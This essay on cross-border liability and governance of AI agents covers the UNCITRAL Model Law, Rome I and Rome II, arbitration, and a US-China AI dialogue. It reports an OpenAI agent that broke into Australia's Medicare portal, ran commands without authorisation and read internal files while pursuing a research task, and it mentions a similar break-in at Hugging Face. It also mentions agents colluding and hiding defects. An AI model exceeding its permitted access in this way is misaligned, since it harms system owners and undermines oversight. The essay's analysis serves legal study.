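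Ruan argues that an open society of agents would lack adequate institutions even if it fully implemented this treaty, the AI Act, Singapore's framework and two American frameworks. Some provisions in these frameworks assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human in charge, and nothing coordinates the frameworks with one another. This criticism does not depend on accepting Parsons's ideas. The treaty concerns states' duties to people, so it was unlikely to include rules for how two purchasing systems complete a deal.

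### Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would have a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November.

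A dialogue and a channel commit two governments to talk, but they don't by themselves give a company or an agent any new duty. They also leave out the EU, Singapore and any other government whose law might apply to an order. A carrier subject to both US sanctions and China's law against foreign sanctions would still face conflicting duties, unless the talks led one government to grant an exception.

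If a group of agents run from one country broke into a company in the other, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, officials could use the incident channel to say whether anyone had ordered the attack. They would first have to find out whose agents were responsible. That would be much easier if the agents had identities that both governments trusted, so the technical work on registries may matter to diplomats too.

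### A proposal for agents that meet

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, held a workshop in Paris in 2026 on governing systems of many agents. The resulting memo makes proposals and binds nobody. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists five areas for action:

- Identify agents through standard IDs and registries.
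- Evaluate how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI.
- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Encourage good behaviour through liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set.

Unlike the European treaty, the memo deals with interactions between agents from the first line. Its second area would also fill the gap that mutual recognition leaves, because testers would examine agents together. But none of its areas covers conflicts between national laws. Two agents could have excellent IDs and pass every joint test, and still face one law that requires human confirmation after acceptance and another that forbids it.

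Several of the proposals also need an authority that doesn't exist. Standard IDs need issuers that people in different countries trust, and automatic containment needs someone with the right to stop other people's agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* models containment on the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets. But a halt for agents would have to work across many platforms, and no standards body has brought their operators together to arrange one. If a faulty tool spread through agents on six platforms, no operator could stop it alone, and an operator that tried to halt all the agents might be liable for the orders it interrupted.

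Purchasing standards are easier to start with, because a buyer can set them without a treaty. The German government or a large manufacturer could refuse to buy from agents that don't name their operator in a signed card. Suppliers in Shenzhen that wanted the business would have a reason to comply, whichever protocol their own government preferred, as long as Chinese law allowed them to name the operator.

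## Who answers when a cross-border interaction goes wrong

The Stuttgart firm could use signed cards and a common protocol to identify whom it is dealing with, but not to determine who pays if the order goes wrong. In a lawsuit, that depends on private international law, which governs which court hears the case, which country's law applies, and whether the judgment can be enforced abroad. Three different countries can be involved. For instance, a Singapore court might decide a claim under Chinese law, and the winner might then have to collect the money in Germany.

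Since an AI agent isn't a legal person, every claim has to be against a company or a human being.

### Choosing a court and collecting the money

Companies often name a court in their contract. If the marketplace's terms assign disputes between users to the Singapore courts, most courts elsewhere would respect that. Without such a clause, the supplier can sue the pump maker in Stuttgart, since EU rules let claimants sue a company where it has its seat. The pump maker can sue the supplier in Shenzhen, but can sue in Germany only if German procedural law recognises some other link, such as assets the supplier keeps there.

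A court judgment is of little use if the loser's money is in a country that won't enforce it. EU countries enforce one another's judgments almost automatically. Singapore and the EU are both parties to the 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements, so a German court should enforce a Singapore judgment if the contract gave the Singapore courts exclusive jurisdiction. China signed the convention in 2017 but had not ratified it by 2025. Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under other treaties or on the basis of reciprocity, which is harder to predict.

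### An order that the pump maker denies

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the $42,400 order without waiting for the manager's approval. The supplier casts the housings, but the pump maker refuses to pay because it believes it never agreed to the order. The supplier sues in Stuttgart.

The German judge determines the applicable law under Rome I, the EU's 2008 regulation on contracts. Article 3 lets the parties choose the law, either expressly or in a way that the contract or the circumstances clearly demonstrate. The marketplace's terms may contain a choice, but a clause such as "Singapore law governs these terms" may cover only each firm's contract with the marketplace, not the sale between the two firms.

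If the parties chose no law, Articles 4 and 5 supply one.

| Contract | Law that normally applies | In the invented order |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the housings | That of the seller's country | China |
| Marketplace's services | That of the service provider's country | Singapore |
| Shipping to Hamburg | That of the carrier's country if the goods start or end there or the sender is based there, otherwise that of the agreed place of delivery | Germany |

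A judge can depart from these rules if the contract has a manifestly closer connection to another country. Under Article 19, a company's country is normally where it has its central administration, so the Irish data centre and the American developer do not change the table.

A treaty replaces most of this for the sale itself. China and Germany both belong to the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), which automatically covers such sales between businesses in the two countries unless they exclude it. German and Chinese judges would therefore start from the same rules on offers, acceptance and defective goods. But the CISG doesn't cover whether a contract is valid or, on the usual view, whether someone had authority to act for a company, and the pump maker is disputing that authority.

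The pump maker may try to use Article 10 of Rome I. To decide whether a contract exists, a court normally applies the law that would govern the contract if it were valid. But a party can rely on its own country's law to show that it didn't consent, if it would be unreasonable to judge its conduct under that other law. This protects, for example, a firm that ignores an unwanted offer and then learns that the sender's law treats silence as acceptance. The pump maker has a weaker case, because it opened an account on a foreign marketplace and sent an agent there to buy. German law might not help it even if it applied, since German courts generally treat a computer's declarations as those of whoever runs it.

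The pump maker could also argue that the agent exceeded its authority. Rome I doesn't cover whether an agent can bind the person it acts for, but its drafters had human agents in mind. A court would probably treat an AI agent as a tool, as the judges did in Amazon's case against Perplexity. Otherwise, it would have to use Germany's own rules to decide which law governs the agent's authority.

Article 9 limits what the parties can choose. A German judge must apply German rules that Germany regards as crucial to its public interests, whatever law governs the contract, and the hypothetical law on human confirmation could be one of these rules. The judge may also, but doesn't have to, give effect to such a rule from the country where the parties must perform the contract, if the rule makes performance unlawful. A German court might therefore apply the German confirmation law and disregard the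 Chinese one on automatic settlement, while a Chinese court might well do the reverse, so the choice of court can decide which firm wins. The judgment settles only who pays whom, and either firm's own authorities can still fine it for breaking their law.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can copy into their own legislation. The model law also covers non-deterministic systems, so it fits agents that run on language models (UNCITRAL, 2025).

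Under Article 5, a court may not deny a contract's validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". The pump maker therefore couldn't escape the order merely because no manager looked at it. It might escape if another law required a human to confirm the order, because the Model Law leaves such laws in force.

Article 7 covers attribution, or whose action a system's action counts as. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, such as the marketplace's accept command, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", which here is the pump maker, not the model's developer or the data centre. An unexpected result does not by itself change the attribution.

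In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong advice about refunds. A tribunal in British Columbia did not need a model law to reject this argument and order the airline to pay.

Article 8, which states may leave out, protects operators in a narrower set of cases. It bars the other side from relying on an action only if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the operator didn't expect it.

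| What the purchasing agent accepts | Could the pump maker reasonably have expected it? | Should the supplier have known it was unexpected? | Can the supplier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60 dollars apiece, without the manager's approval | Probably | No | Yes |
| 12 dollars apiece, after misreading its own instructions | Perhaps not | No | Yes |
| 106 dollars apiece, after losing a decimal point | No | Yes, since its own quote was 11 dollars | No |

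No state appears to have enacted the Model Law by December 2026. The more than one hundred jurisdictions mentioned in a UN Information Service announcement (2024) had enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce. The UN General Assembly has recommended the Model Law to all states, so some could still enact it.

Even if many states enacted it, courts would still have to choose between national laws. In a country that left out Article 8, for instance, the 106-dollar order would depend on the general law of mistake. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal asked what the programmer of the trading software knew. That question is much harder for an agent that nobody programmed to accept any particular price.

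Firms can also deal with some of this in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms for this purpose, drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the draft of 28 May.

### A wrong number that floods a brewery

Suppose a brewery in Linz, Austria, buys the finished pumps from the Stuttgart firm. The brewery has no contract with the supplier, but its maintenance agent asks the supplier's sales agent how tightly to fasten the housings. The sales agent answers 80 newton metres instead of 18. The housings crack, and the flood costs the brewery 90,000 euros.

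Rome II, the EU's 2007 regulation on harm outside contracts, normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the event that caused it happened or where its indirect consequences are felt. Austrian law therefore governs the claim, even though the number came from a Chinese company's agent and the brewery's owner in Munich also loses profit.

This rule has exceptions. If both sides are based in the same country, that country's law applies. If the case is manifestly closer to another country, for example because the parties already have a contract there, a court can apply that country's law instead. The pump maker's own claim for a flooded plant might therefore fall under the law that governs the sale. Rome II also excludes violations of privacy, so it wouldn't cover a claim by the Shenzhen engineer if somebody leaked her name.

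A court might treat the wrong number as a defect in the pump. Separate rules in Rome II would then apply, and they would probably also lead to Austrian law if the pumps were on sale there. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but only individuals can claim under it, so the brewery could not.

Under Article 17, a court judging how the supplier behaved takes account of the rules of safety and conduct in force where and when the event that caused the liability happened. It considers these rules as facts and only as far as appropriate. In a lawsuit over a crash in India, for example, a European judge would take into account which side of the road Indian drivers use. If a Chinese safety standard recommended 80 newton metres, the supplier could cite the standard to argue that it had been careful, but the court would still decide liability under Austrian law.

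With an agent, it is unclear where this event happened. The sales agent may have produced the number on a server in Singapore, using a French model and instructions written in Shenzhen.

The brewery might do best to sue the pump maker, with which it has a contract, and leave the pump maker to recover the money from the supplier in Shenzhen. If the brewery sued the supplier in Austria and won, it would have to enforce an Austrian judgment in China.

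Losses in several countries make the choice of court harder. The EU's Court of Justice has let victims of online harm claim part of their compensation in the courts of each country where they suffer part of the harm. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024) reports an expert's testimony that this would be untenable for disputes in virtual worlds. The expert preferred to let victims sue where their life is centred. A company whose agents lost money on platforms in 20 countries might want a similar rule.

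### What the Hague Conference leaves open

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is an intergovernmental organisation that drafts treaties on these matters. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy*, a January 2026 paper by its secretariat, lists unsettled issues for automated contracts. Courts may be unable to locate the parties. If the contract names no court or law, it is unclear which connecting factor to use, and traditional ideas about forming and performing a contract may not fit. The paper also leaves open how existing treaties apply to AI disputes, what happens when countries regulate automated contracts differently, and how far consumer protection limits the parties' choice of law.

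Rome I illustrates the problem of locating parties. If an unidentified agent sells a dataset to the Stuttgart firm, the judge can't apply the law of the seller's country. Under Article 4, the judge can fall back on the law of the country most closely connected with the contract, which might be Germany because nothing else is known. But the pump maker still has nobody to sue and no assets to seize. Better choice-of-law rules would do little about that, but a reliable identity system would help if it disclosed names to foreign claimants. The planned Chinese system would hold the seller's name, but a German court couldn't order the two Chinese agencies to reveal it.

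The HCCH paper mentions three factors that could determine which country's law applies to an organisation that runs through code and has no obvious seat: where its core developers are, a choice of law written into the code, and the country most closely connected with its activities. The developers' location would work badly for AI agents because firms in many countries use American models.

The paper does not propose a treaty. The secretariat asked member states to let it keep monitoring the subject and report back in 2027. It has limited resources and gives higher priority to central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens.

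The follow-up during 2026 came mainly from UNCITRAL. In June, UNCITRAL (2026) reported on a compilation of the provisions of its six texts on electronic commerce, including the Model Law. It has also been exploring whether to write a harmonised text on digital platforms, which could cover platforms' duties to check their users and procedures for settling disputes. Such a text could matter more to the Singapore marketplace than the compilation, but work on it is at an early stage.

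### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that the American company OpenAI was running internally opened non-public files without authorisation on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had no agent of its own, so this was not an interaction between agents, but the Australian authorities still had to work out who should answer for what a foreign company's agent had done.

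The agent was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The table gives the main dates in Australian time, largely from the government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

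| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident during a review of past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email in a daily check |
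| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review |

OpenAI waited about a month after finding the break-in before it told anyone in Australia, and the email came 83 days after the break-in itself. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

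In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI had taken no more than 48 hours to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

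In September, the government said an inquiry would examine whether it could charge OpenAI with a crime (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). No prosecution has followed. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime (Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). The same article also states that the agent broke no current law, but this is the article's own wording, not a finding by the police or a court.

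A prosecution would be difficult in any case. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent can't have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had them. Even if a rule like Article 7 of the Model Law covered crimes, it would make the break-in OpenAI's act without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant it to happen.

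Much of this problem could be avoided by a "failure to prevent" offence, which the government has accepted a recommendation to consider. It would apply to companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to stop the harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or to allow independent checks of their models. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and has not published the full review.

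Fines may still be hard to enforce abroad. Courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines, so an American court probably wouldn't make OpenAI pay an Australian one. OpenAI has a strong reason to pay anyway because it has customers in Australia, but a small developer with no business there would have much less reason.

### Arbitration

Firms can avoid some of these problems by letting private arbitrators decide their disputes. More than 170 states, including China, Germany, Singapore and the United States, belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards and lets them refuse on only a few grounds. An award made in Singapore would therefore give the pump maker a much better chance of collecting money in Shenzhen than a German judgment would.

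An operator that denies being bound by its agent's deal will also deny being bound by any arbitration clause the agent accepted, and courts can refuse to enforce an award if the arbitration agreement was invalid. The marketplace can reduce this risk by putting the clause in the terms that a person at each firm accepts when opening an account, so that the firm's consent to arbitration doesn't depend on what its agents do later.

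Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. If the supplier has a 60 percent chance of winning $42,400, its claim is worth $25,440 on average. The supplier wouldn't pursue the claim if lawyers and arbitrators cost $30,000 that it couldn't recover, but it would if the marketplace offered an online procedure for $2,000.

Some platforms might go further and have software decide the dispute and move the money. This works without a court as long as the platform holds enough of the loser's money. If it doesn't, the winner needs a national court to enforce the decision, and the HCCH's January paper lists the enforceability of such decisions as an open question.

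Arbitration binds only those who agreed to it, so it would not help the brewery in Linz, the engineer in Shenzhen or the Australian government. Arbitrators also can't release the carrier from US sanctions, and a court can refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy. Most arbitrations are private, so other firms might have no published decision to learn from even after a hundred disputes about agents.

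### When agents' habits could bind their operators

Agents may come to rely on practices that no contract mentions. Suppose the two firms' agents have closed fifty orders in which the sales agent wrote "we will arrange" and the supplier then shipped the goods. By the fifty-first order, the price of aluminium has risen, and the supplier denies that those words were an acceptance. Under one proposal, courts would treat settled practices among agents as norms that bind the operators, even if no human had agreed to them.

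The law already does something similar for merchants. Article 9 of the CISG binds firms to practices they have established between themselves, and to usages that are widely known and regularly observed in their trade if the firms knew or ought to have known of those usages. The fifty orders could well count as an established practice, since both firms had the logs and neither objected. A court could reach this result without new law.

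Binding a firm to a habit of the whole marketplace is harder to justify. Merchants usually know the customs of their trade, but the pump maker may not know what its agent has picked up from other agents. A court could say that the firm should have known, because it chose to trade there. That is reasonable for a practice described in the marketplace's help pages, but much less so for one that could be found only by searching millions of messages.

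The naming-game experiments give further reason for caution, because a few committed agents can sometimes overturn a convention. A practice that looks settled could disappear within a month, and different parts of a marketplace may settle on different practices. A firm with 500 agents might deliberately create a usage and then sue under it. If all the sales agents don't disclose defects because they run on the same model, a court that called this a custom would impose one developer's training choice on everyone who buys pumps.

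The proposal is more convincing when courts use a practice as evidence of what a message meant. If nearly every agent on the marketplace writes the day first, a judge can reasonably read 05/06 as 5 June. Courts need much stronger proof before they use a practice to create or remove duties, including evidence that many independent operators followed it and had a real chance to notice and object. No practice can override a mandatory law. If agents habitually matched one another's prices, for instance, a competition authority might treat the habit as evidence of an offence.

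Agents' practices also cannot entirely replace national law. HCCH's 2024 paper reports doubt about whether Rome I lets people in a virtual world choose a law they developed there. A recital of Rome I lets parties write non-state rules into their contract, but some country's law still governs that contract. Arbitrators have more freedom. Germany and Singapore base their arbitration laws on another UNCITRAL model law, which requires arbitrators to take account of trade usages and lets the parties choose rules that no state has enacted. The first decision on whether agents' habits bind their operators may therefore come from an arbitrator, and it may never become public.
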